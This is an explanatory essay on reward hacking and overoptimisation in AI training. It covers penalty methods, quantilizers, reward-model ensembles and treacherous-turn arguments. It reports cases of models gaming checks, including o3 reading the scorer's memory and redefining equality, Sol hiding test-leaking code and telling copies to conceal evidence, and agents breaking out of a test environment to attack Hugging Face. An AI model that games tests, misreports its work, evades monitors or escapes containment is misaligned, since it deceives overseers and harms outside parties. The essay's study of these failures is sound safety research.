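Chatbot developers use a penalty instead of a fixed limit. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If the reward has no upper limit, neither does the factor, so the penalty can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan derived a different penalty from their definition of a proxy. They call U a proxy for V if the two are positively correlated, with correlation r, across the states and actions that a chosen base policy visits. Elsewhere, U can be wrong by any amount. In their traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with many human drivers, and U is the average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But self-driving cars trained to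 raise the average speed block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flows freely and the cars behind them never get on. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so nobody could predict it from the correlation in ordinary driving.

The theorem gives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves V:

(gain in V) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in U) / σ_U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where σ_V and σ_U are the standard deviations of V and U under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. It is the average of (new frequency / base frequency) − 1 over the new policy's behaviour.

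To see why this holds, we measure U and V in standard deviations and write U as r × V plus an error, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that changing the policy can move the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any gain in U beyond that must come from V.

A quantilizer makes the actions it selects from 1/q times as likely, so its χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.9 and U is normally distributed. With q = 0.1, U rises by 1.75 standard deviations. The error accounts for at most 1.31 of them, so V must rise by at least 0.5. With q = 0.01, U rises by 2.67, but the error could account for 4.34, so V may have fallen. If r is only 0.5, no value of q guarantees an improvement.

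KL divergence averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio, whereas χ² averages the ratio itself. If a new policy makes an answer a million times as likely, the ratio is a million but its logarithm is only about 14. The trick that exploited heavy-tailed rewards with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 has a χ² of about 100 million, so a χ² penalty would rule it out.

The new penalty applies to the states a policy reaches as well as the choices it makes in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step can still push the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty of the usual kind on choices alone can guarantee an improvement in V. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers a single question,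 but it matters for systems that hold long conversations or use tools.

They compared the penalties in five settings. The other three were a simulated pandemic, where the proxy ignores the political cost of lockdowns; a chatbot, with a large reward model standing in for V; and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median V over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

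| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on visits | χ² on visits | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −10.7 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

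Without a penalty, V fell well below the base policy in every setting, and in each one at least one penalty prevented this. Penalising visits helped much more than replacing KL with χ². KL did slightly better than χ² in the pandemic setting, and for the chatbot the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs.

These figures make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because each one is for the penalty strength that gave the highest V. A designer who cannot measure V would have to guess the strength, or calculate it from a correlation that is also unknown. The χ² penalty on visits performed well over a wider range of strengths, so a rough guess may be enough. A more basic limit is that the bound doesn't cover policies that do anything the base policy never does. Laidlaw and colleagues also constructed cases where a policy improves both U and V but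 the bound cannot guarantee any gain.

### Scoring uncertain answers pessimistically

Reward models are least reliable on answers unlike their training data. Pessimistic scoring lowers the reward where the model is uncertain, so the optimiser has less to gain there. The usual method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and take a low estimate from them. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2, and a strange one 3, 6 and 9. The strange answer has the higher average (6 compared with 5), but the ordinary one has the higher minimum.

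Using three models is very effective against independent errors. If each model has a one in 1,000 chance of badly overrating an answer, all three will badly overrate the same answer only once in a billion answers. But if even a tenth of these errors are shared by all three, this happens about once in 10,000 answers.

Ensemble members usually learn from the same human judgements and often start from the same pretrained network. Training each one on a different random sample of the data makes them differ where there is little data, but it doesn't remove a preference found throughout the data, such as a liking for long and confident answers. Every member will learn that preference, and their agreement will look like certainty. An optimiser that raises the minimum score then tends to favour answers they all overrate. Aouad and colleagues cite two groups that reduced overoptimisation with ensembles,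 one of which concluded in its paper's title that "reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Recent work has mainly improved how systems estimate uncertainty and act on it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gets its estimates from an ensemble or by prompting a language model, and uses them in training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) needs only one reward model, which represents each answer internally as a list of numbers. The method lowers an answer's reward as its list moves further from the average for the original model's answers, especially in directions where those answers vary little, so pessimism here is another way of staying close to a baseline.

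*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should output a probability distribution instead of a single score. It then derives an adjusted reward from that distribution, for example by letting an adversary distort it subject to a KL-divergence penalty. For a normal distribution, the resulting worst case is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) makes the boldest claim. It takes the worst case over an ensemble when training directly on comparisons, and offers a proof that this avoids overoptimisation. Such a proof addresses errors from limited data, not bias in the comparisons themselves.

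Caution at one stage of training can also do harm at the next. Developers often train a model first on a fixed set of data (offline) and then on answers it writes itself (online). *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied this sequence in reasoning models, with an ensemble of three small reward models as the proxy. It reports that a stronger offline penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, amplified reward hacking when the online stage reached answers unlike those the reward models had learned from. Developers generally assume that such a penalty makes the online stage safer. If the finding holds for larger models, they will have to test the effects of caution over the whole of training, not one stage at a time.

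### One unrestrained component

Yudkowsky has a similar worry about finished systems. An advanced system may rank options at many stages, such as when it proposes plans, predicts their effects and decides how to carry them out. Strong optimisation at any of these stages can undo restraint at the others, as in the example of the component that minimised memory.

The quantilizer's guarantee shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a planning component searches a billion human-like plans and passes on the 1,000 with the highest U. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then picks at random from the best ten. The system has now selected from the top 10⁻⁸ of the original billion, so the limit on expected harm is 100 million times the baseline's expected harm instead of 100 times.

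Like a satisficer, a quantilizer could hand its task to a maximiser, but MIRI argues that it will rarely do so if its baseline rarely does. This argument is good when the baseline is a person filling a cauldron but weaker when it is a software engineer, because engineers write and run optimisers every day.

Yudkowsky also warns that a strong search will find loopholes in an imperfect definition of mild optimisation. This applies more to penalties than to quantilizers, because a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of plans rather than searching for plans that a penalty would miss. But the objection about components applies to both, and fully answering it requires knowing how every part of the system selects among options. That is hard for a neural network, because nobody designed its parts individually.

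### What restraint costs

A quantilizer can only do things that its baseline sometimes does. The table shows how U and the limit on harm change with q, if U is normally distributed and the baseline's expected harm is 0.001.

| q | Average gain in U (standard deviations) | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 |

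Each step multiplies the permitted harm by ten but adds less to U than the step before. A designer who weighed both columns would probably stop early. A company competing for customers may not, because customers can see the improvement in U immediately, while the harm is rare and may fall on other people. If a rival moves from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001, its product gains another 0.7 standard deviations, and the more cautious company has to match this or explain why its product is worse. Companies are therefore likely to give up voluntary restraint over time unless something holds all of them to it.

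The usual reply is that useful work may need only moderate optimisation, and the diminishing gains in the table support this. A system that reliably worked as well as a skilled person on their best day in a hundred would be very valuable, particularly if developers could run thousands of fast copies. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also implies that some optimisation of a suitable proxy is better than none. In Aouad and colleagues' model, optimising harder adds nothing once the comparisons, rather than the KL limit, cap the possible gain. If every comparison is relevant, that happens at about 7 nats for 600 comparisons and about 13 nats for 300,000.

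Restraining the optimiser loses much more of the possible improvement on some tasks than on others. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic and glucose simulations, the best restrained policies achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on V itself. In the pandemic simulation they achieved only about 20%, which suggests that good policies there differ more from the base policy.

Restraint is most limiting when people want results that no person would produce. If a scientist would find a certain cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about 10⁻¹² to find it reliably in one draw, and the limit on harm is then meaningless unless the baseline is almost perfectly safe. Over a long project, a system can use a much larger q at each step. If it takes a hundred steps, each in the top 1% of what a scientist might do, it can reach a result that a scientist would reach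 with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰⁰. But the permitted harm compounds too, so the guarantee breaks down over a hundred separate choices. People could restore some protection by checking the work between steps, provided that they can recognise a harmful step, or a harmful combination of steps that each look harmless, before the next step begins.

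## Does good behaviour at low capability predict good behaviour at high capability?

Developers can watch a system while it is too weak to do much damage, and make it more capable only if it behaves well. This is more convenient than checking a capable system's work at every step, and developers rely on it to some extent whenever they test one model before building the next. The context-change argument is that good behaviour at low capability may be little evidence of how a system will behave once it has gained new abilities, even if its objective stays the same.

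### What tests on a weak system can establish

Tests on a weak system sample only that system's behaviour, so good results don't guarantee that a more capable system will behave well. Suppose an inspector draws 3,000 balls at random from a large barrel and all are white. She can be 95% confident that fewer than one ball in 1,000 in that barrel is black, but she has no such guarantee about a second barrel.

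A system may still behave the same way after it becomes more capable. Physicists have excellent reasons to expect that electrons will have the same mass next year, even though nobody can prove it. The argument therefore needs specific reasons to think that a gain in capability will change how a system behaves, and Yudkowsky gives three.

One reason good behaviour at low capability may not predict good behaviour at high capability is that a wider set of options can contain a new maximum. The smile machine could find one without new equipment, by learning from an encyclopedia that heroin makes people euphoric.

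A system may also behave well on purpose. If it can predict that its programmers would change its objective after seeing a bad plan, it can score higher in the long run by behaving as they hope until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

More computation can also make another part of a system behave strangely. For example, a system that multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability may choose sensibly while it considers only ordinary outcomes. Once it has enough computation to consider bizarre ones, outcomes with a tiny probability and a huge payoff may dominate its choices.

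To separate the first two cases formally, we need the system's beliefs as well as its options. Let E₁ and E₂ be expected values under its beliefs before and after its options widen, and let π₁ and π₂ be the policies it picks at those times because they have the highest expected U. With V₀ again as the value of never switching the system on, wider options cause a harmful context change when

E₁[V | π₁] > V₀ and E₂[V | π₂] < V₀.

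Here the system hides nothing, because at first its own beliefs imply that its plan will turn out well for people. In a treacherous turn they imply the opposite. Let V_early count only what happens before the system gains its wider options. Then

E₁[V_early | π₁] > V₀ and E₁[V | π₁] < V₀,

with V₀ measured over the matching period. People who watch the system up to that point see good results, although the system already expects an outcome they would hate.

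These inequalities define the two failures but do not show that either is likely. Whether the first failure occurs depends on how U and V are related among options the system has not yet reached, and tests on a weak system cannot sample those options.

### The safety-test objection

Danaher, who summarised Bostrom's smile case for the IEET, thought that many people would find the worry easy to answer. Their answer, which he called the safety test objection, is that rigorously testing an AI in a constrained environment before release should ensure that it poses no existential risk. A parallel version relies on the AI's weakness instead of its confinement. Cautious engineers would discard every system that misbehaves while it is weak, so only benevolent ones would become strong.

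Yudkowsky answers that this can fail at several points. The fastest project may not be run by cautious people. The tests may reject every system anyone knows how to build, until somebody gets frustrated and lowers the standard. The constrained environment may leak, if only through the people who watch the system and act on what they see. A system that modifies itself may lose the properties it had when it passed the tests. Even if none of this happens, the context still changes when the system is released.

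For systems that can model their testers, he compares the tests to vetting a possible con man. Suppose a man is due to pay you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. On Tuesday you ask him for five dollars a hundred times, and he hands it over every time. An honest man and a con man would both do that, so if you began by thinking there was a 10% chance that he was a con man, you should still think so.

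This assumes that the con man never slips. If he slipped on 5% of requests, independently each time, his chance of getting through a hundred without a slip would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A clean record would then cut your suspicion from 10% to less than 0.1%. A safety test is therefore stronger evidence when the system is worse at hiding what it would do later, and a weak system is likely to be bad at this.

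Danaher was troubled that the argument seems to imply that no amount of testing could ever rule out a treacherous turn. He later compared it to a defence of religious belief in which any amount of apparent evil might secretly serve a good purpose. Yudkowsky replied that a con man has an obvious reason to cultivate a warm handshake, whereas it takes a far-fetched story to explain why a benevolent being would create malaria. He also accepts evidence other than outward behaviour. If engineers recorded all of a system's reasoning from the start, in a form it could not alter, they might catch its first thought about concealment before it had learned to conceal anything.

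Other critics accept that the two situations differ but doubt that the difference matters. They argue that most changes in circumstances do not affect most properties. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A change in circumstances is therefore not enough to show that a safe AI will become unsafe.

Those who share Yudkowsky's view reply that gaining power is a relevant change. How a colleague behaves as mock dictator of a small town, where the residents can still throw him out, is poor evidence of how he would behave in command of an army. An alignment researcher objected that nobody will hand over a country after one such test, and that there will be many generations of AI systems, which will do an intern's work, then a junior employee's, and later manage whole teams. For people to be fooled until the end, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly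 while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher instead expected a series of increasingly large, visible failures, but allowed that people might explain them away.

Another participant in that exchange thought companies would probably explain them away. In this scenario, a company sees a failure, invests too little in solving it, and then needs the model for its products. It applies a technique that makes the failure rarer, so the model is usable but its remaining faults are harder to detect. The company then builds a more capable model.

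The two sides therefore agree that there may be warnings, but disagree about whether the warnings will be clear and whether developers will respond to them well enough. Comparing weaker and stronger systems can test at least whether the warnings are clear.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

The best-known early comparison is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used four simulated environments: road traffic; a pandemic in a city modelled on Austin, Texas; blood glucose control; and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane up a river. They wrote nine proxies for these environments, each with a known fault. They trained agents on the proxy, U, then scored them on the intended reward, V.

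Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table shows how V changed as the networks grew.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Did V fall? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too little weight on acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
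| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

V fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those it fell suddenly, at a network size where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes phase transitions. When the agent was rewarded for average speed instead of journey time, cars controlled by smaller networks joined the motorway and slowed the other cars a little. Cars controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp to keep the main road flowing, as the self-driving cars did in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests.

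In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both infections and restrictions low on average, which is a good result by most standards. But the public had to accept strict rules before seeing any sign of an outbreak, which could be politically damaging.

The glucose result is more debatable. Larger networks were better at preventing dangerously low blood sugar, and they used more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they defined V as the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. A patient with good insurance would probably prefer the larger network.

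Capability sometimes helped. In the Riverraid version with a penalty for shooting, larger networks steered better and survived longer, and collected more points on the way, so U and V rose together. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting at anything.)

Pan and colleagues also let the self-driving cars control their acceleration more finely, which left U about the same but lowered V. They gave the pandemic agent better information by testing more of the population for infection, and this lowered V slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that neglected smooth movement raised V at first and then lowered it, even though larger networks had done no harm with that proxy. Longer training is more a change in optimisation strength than in capability, so this result fits better with the rise and fall that Gao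 and colleagues measured.

A designer could not have used correlation with V to spot most of the bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs, both for agents that had done less than 1% of their training and for fully trained ones. It was usually strongly positive, including in cases where V later fell.

The abrupt changes are the most worrying result for anyone who relies on tests of weaker systems, because a designer who plotted V against size would have seen nothing wrong until the abrupt change. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network, but every detector did poorly on at least one task. One detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 89% of the time on a traffic bottleneck task, but only 45% of the time on the pandemic task, which is worse than the 50% expected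 from guessing.

These experiments establish that the predicted pattern occurs, and that it can occur without warning. They cannot show how common it is, since the researchers wrote the faulty proxies themselves. The networks were also small and had learned only from their own simulator, so the agent that stopped on the ramp had no information that anyone wanted the passengers to arrive. The pattern is not universal either. When Gao and colleagues tried two sizes of language model, the larger one did not exploit its reward model any more than the smaller one.

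### Language models that know they are cheating

Modern language models have some idea of what people want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest that exploitation still escalates as models become more capable, from padding answers to inventing plausible reasoning, to manipulating the judge, to tampering with the tests. They propose this progression as a hypothesis for organising a large literature and do not measure it. More direct evidence comes from giving models tasks where cheating is rewarded.

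METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 a range of software and research tasks and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. It wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and disabled the mechanism the scorer needed to time it properly. In another, it redefined equality so that any answer would count as equal to the right one.

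An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and about 30% of runs on a second set. On one task in the second set, every run eventually included cheating. METR thinks the higher rate may be because the model could read the whole scoring program in the second set, though those tasks were also harder. The true rates could be higher, since two detection methods used on an older model's runs found five cases between them and agreed on only two.

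When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. When the instructions said the work would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs, although METR acknowledges that the scenario may have looked contrived. Hibbard had expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to learn what people mean. o3 apparently had learned this, but it still chose the higher score.

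### Which models cheat more?

METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models but did not measure this. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made a comparison possible with *ImpossibleBench*. They took existing programming tasks and changed the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code gives the right output, to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. A model that follows the instructions must fail the changed tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

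They altered 349 real software repair tasks and 103 shorter programming problems. In one version of each, they changed a single expected result, and in another they added a test that contradicts an existing one. With a single changed result, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs but only 2.9% of the short problems. The table gives some results for software repairs with contradictory tests.

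| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with an option to stop and call a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | much smaller fall |

Across all the models they tested, the more capable ones generally cheated more, but this did not hold within every family. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 were newer and more capable than Claude Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less. OpenAI's newer models improved less clearly. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a set of four small tests partly adapted from METR's, found a similar order. In those tests, o3 cheated most, followed by o1-preview, and Claude 3.5 and Opus 4 both cheated less than Claude 3.7. Among the Claude models, cheating therefore rose and then fell as capability increased.

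Anthropic also published results on impossible tasks in its system card for Opus 4.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model). Zhong and colleagues note that the card does not disclose how Anthropic built or scored those tasks, so its figures are hard to check against theirs.

### Ability and inclination

A cheating rate combines two quantities. One is inclination, or how often a model tries to cheat, and the other is ability, or how often an attempt succeeds. Since Zhong and colleagues count only successful cheats,

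cheating rate = (share of runs with an attempt) × (share of attempts that succeed).

Suppose a weak model tries to cheat in 60% of runs and succeeds in 30% of those attempts, so it cheats successfully in 18% of runs. A stronger model that tries in only 40% of runs but succeeds in 90% of its attempts cheats successfully in 36% of runs, which is twice the rate, although it is less inclined to cheat. The general rise in cheating with capability in *ImpossibleBench* could therefore come entirely from stronger models being better at cheating.

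Falling cheating rates are easier to interpret. Opus 4.1 is presumably no worse than Sonnet 3.7 at editing a test file, so if it cheats less, it must be trying less often. Better concealment can't explain the fall, because every pass is a cheat even if nobody notices how the model did it. A model might still cheat less because it recognises that it is being tested.

The effect of instructions also shows that a model's inclination to cheat can change while its ability stays the same. On the short problems, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under one set of instructions and in 1% when it was told to stop and report a faulty test. The same changes reduced o3's rate only from over 85% to 33%. Some of the difference may come from confusion, since the loosest instructions asked the models both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests.

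Ability shows up more clearly in how the models cheat. Claude models edited the tests in over 79% of their cheats that Zhong and colleagues classified. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 once wrote a type of object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed. o3 made a comparison give different results depending on what the program had done immediately before. Making the tests read-only stops a model that can only edit them, but not one that has found these other methods. The context-change argument describes this widening of options.

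Models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier, perhaps because they understood the code better. Letting a model resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average success rate on the original software tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. More attempts with feedback are a form of stronger selection, so stronger optimisation increased cheating even without a change of model.

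### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

By mid-2026, cheating had become common enough to interfere with measurements of model capability. METR summarises a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different figures depending on how it scored cheating.

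| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this method puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest of METR's three estimates corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the run shows little about whether the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding cheating runs leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

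In METR's standard software for letting models act, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. Among other things, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. METR believed that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. If so, its unusually high cheating rate is probably due more to inclination or the wording of its instructions than to unusual ability.

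METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI had avoided training the model against its written reasoning, which would have given it a reason to hide its intentions there, and its monitoring had caught several incidents. A company that detects crude cheating would probably also detect a more systematic attempt to gain power. (METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR says this did not alter its conclusions.)

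For the same reason, METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults. In some of the incidents, Sol told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and it often reasoned about being evaluated. A cleaner record could mean that training had removed the inclination to cheat, or that models had learned to evade the monitors. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which is true from an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

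### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measured skill at breaking into computer systems. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is their report.

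Their general explanation is that the agents were trying to get a high score. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents were active that week. Each was supposedly confined to its own environment, but they coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

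This is a problem for the safety test objection in its original form, because the harm happened during the test. Danaher's argument depends on the test environment containing the system, which becomes harder to ensure as systems get better at breaking into computers. It also shows that the same sort of aim can have much larger effects when the systems are more capable. In 2025, o3 looked for its answer in the memory of a scoring program, and a year later, agents pursuing a higher score broke into another company's computers.

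### Did earlier models give warning?

There were warning signs before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A year earlier, METR had described models tampering with scoring programs. The contents of OpenAI's technical report list two earlier episodes involving Artifactory, a store for software packages. In May, agents used it in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. They then used another flaw in the same software to leave their test environment and reach Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the events of May.

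METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing about it.

So language models seem to differ from Pan and colleagues' simulations, where smaller networks gave no sign of what larger ones would do. Language models' failures were visible early and grew in size, as the researcher who expected many generations of AI had predicted. One likely reason is that language models write down much of their reasoning in readable words, while a small network that controls a car does not.

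But the early signs did not prevent the attack, as the more pessimistic participant in that debate had feared. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". It would be the last if the next systems were much better at avoiding detection, but it is less likely to be the last if developers can keep reading their models' reasoning.

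Developers can influence whether good behaviour at low capability predicts good behaviour at high capability by how they respond when they catch a model cheating. In its 2025 report, METR warned that using a second model to look for cheating during training, and punishing whatever it finds, also rewards any cheating it misses. METR cited experiments in which strong training of this kind taught models to evade the monitor. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, two Claude models detected 86–89% of the cheats on short problems but only 42–65% of those on software repairs. One cheat got through because the cheating model had explained it as a way to keep the program compatible with older versions.

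METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring program, then fixing it without penalising the model. This takes more work than penalising the model, and each fix covers only one exploit, so a more capable model may find another. But it removes the reward for cheating without rewarding concealment, so the behaviour of today's models remains better evidence of how the next ones will behave.

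## Do trained systems pursue goals as the predictions assume?

A model that tampers with a scoring program behaves as if its goal were a high score. Edge instantiation and decoupling both assume a system like this, which searches hard for whatever raises its objective. Researchers call a system goal-directed if it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome, across varied situations. The smile machine and the broom are goal-directed because the people who made them up described them that way. A neural network gets whatever goals it has from training, and training on a reward does not necessarily produce a system that seeks the reward.

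### What the reward does in training

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for neural networks, an agent takes action a in state s and receives a reward R. The training algorithm then changes the network's parameters, θ, by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ ln π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action, α is a small step size, and ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Suppose a robot turns left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its only parameter and starts at 0. It turns left, and the gradient is 0.5. With α = 0.4, a reward of 1 raises z to 0.2 and the probability of turning left from 50% to 55%. A reward of 5 raises the probability to 73%.

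The reward is only a multiplier in this formula, so the robot does not need to detect it or know that it exists. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made this point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would give up the pizza to get the reward. Many agents could collect a lot of reward in training without this preference.

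Turner later limited the essay's argument to training methods that do not build a model of the agent's surroundings. A program that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is built to seek reward. Methods without such a model might still produce a network that has learned to plan internally, so we can't tell what a network seeks from its training algorithm alone.

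A trained network might seek the reward, seek something that correlated with the reward in training, or have no stable goal, only habits that worked in the situations it met. A post on Redwood Research's blog points out that several rival theories of AI motivation have the same justification, which is that an AI with the proposed motivation would behave in ways that training reinforces. High reward in training is therefore poor evidence for one theory over another. A single model could also combine these possibilities, for example by seeking high scores in programming tasks and following habits in conversation.

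Cheating by frontier models looks like evidence that they seek reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* also reports "various signs" of such motives, and argues that they might be easy to satisfy because developers can simply give the model a high score. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, disagrees about what the cheating shows. Nearly all the known cases involve unintended solutions to a task, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. He distinguishes this from searching for whatever input would get the highest output from the reward model.

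His distinction is sound, but it doesn't establish the model's motive. A model that seeks reward would write in the expected answers, and so would one that seeks to make tests pass, which correlates with reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an evaluation, where a high score would not normally feed back into training. They may have sought the score for its own sake or treated the evaluation as if it were training. The difference matters for predicting what such agents would do when nobody is scoring them.

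### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on correlates uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

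This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, so in the terms used for the smile machine, U was equal to V. But while the coin is always at the end, an agent that runs right and an agent that seeks coins both earn 10 per level, so the reward does not distinguish between them. If the coin is somewhere else in a share f of the levels, an agent that ignores it can lose up to 10f per level on average, and training can then favour the coin-seeker.

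The more often the researchers put the coin in a random place during training, the less common the failure became. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins spread over just the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with another method, which left the training levels unchanged. Its agent kept learning in the new levels and went for the coin, even though it got no information about reward there.

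These results support both Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard that examples can fit two rules equally well and Hibbard's hope that better examples will teach the right rule. The fix was easy because the researchers already knew which two things had been confused. Chatbot designers would need to think of every feature that accompanies good answers and then train on cases where it doesn't.

CoinRun is weaker evidence for edge instantiation. The agent may not have had "reach the wall" as a goal, since a habit of moving right whenever the way is clear would produce the same behaviour. It did not look for more walls or for ways to reach them faster than the game allows. A system would behave like the smile machine only if it had the wrong goal and also searched widely for ways to achieve it.

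### A taste for sweetness

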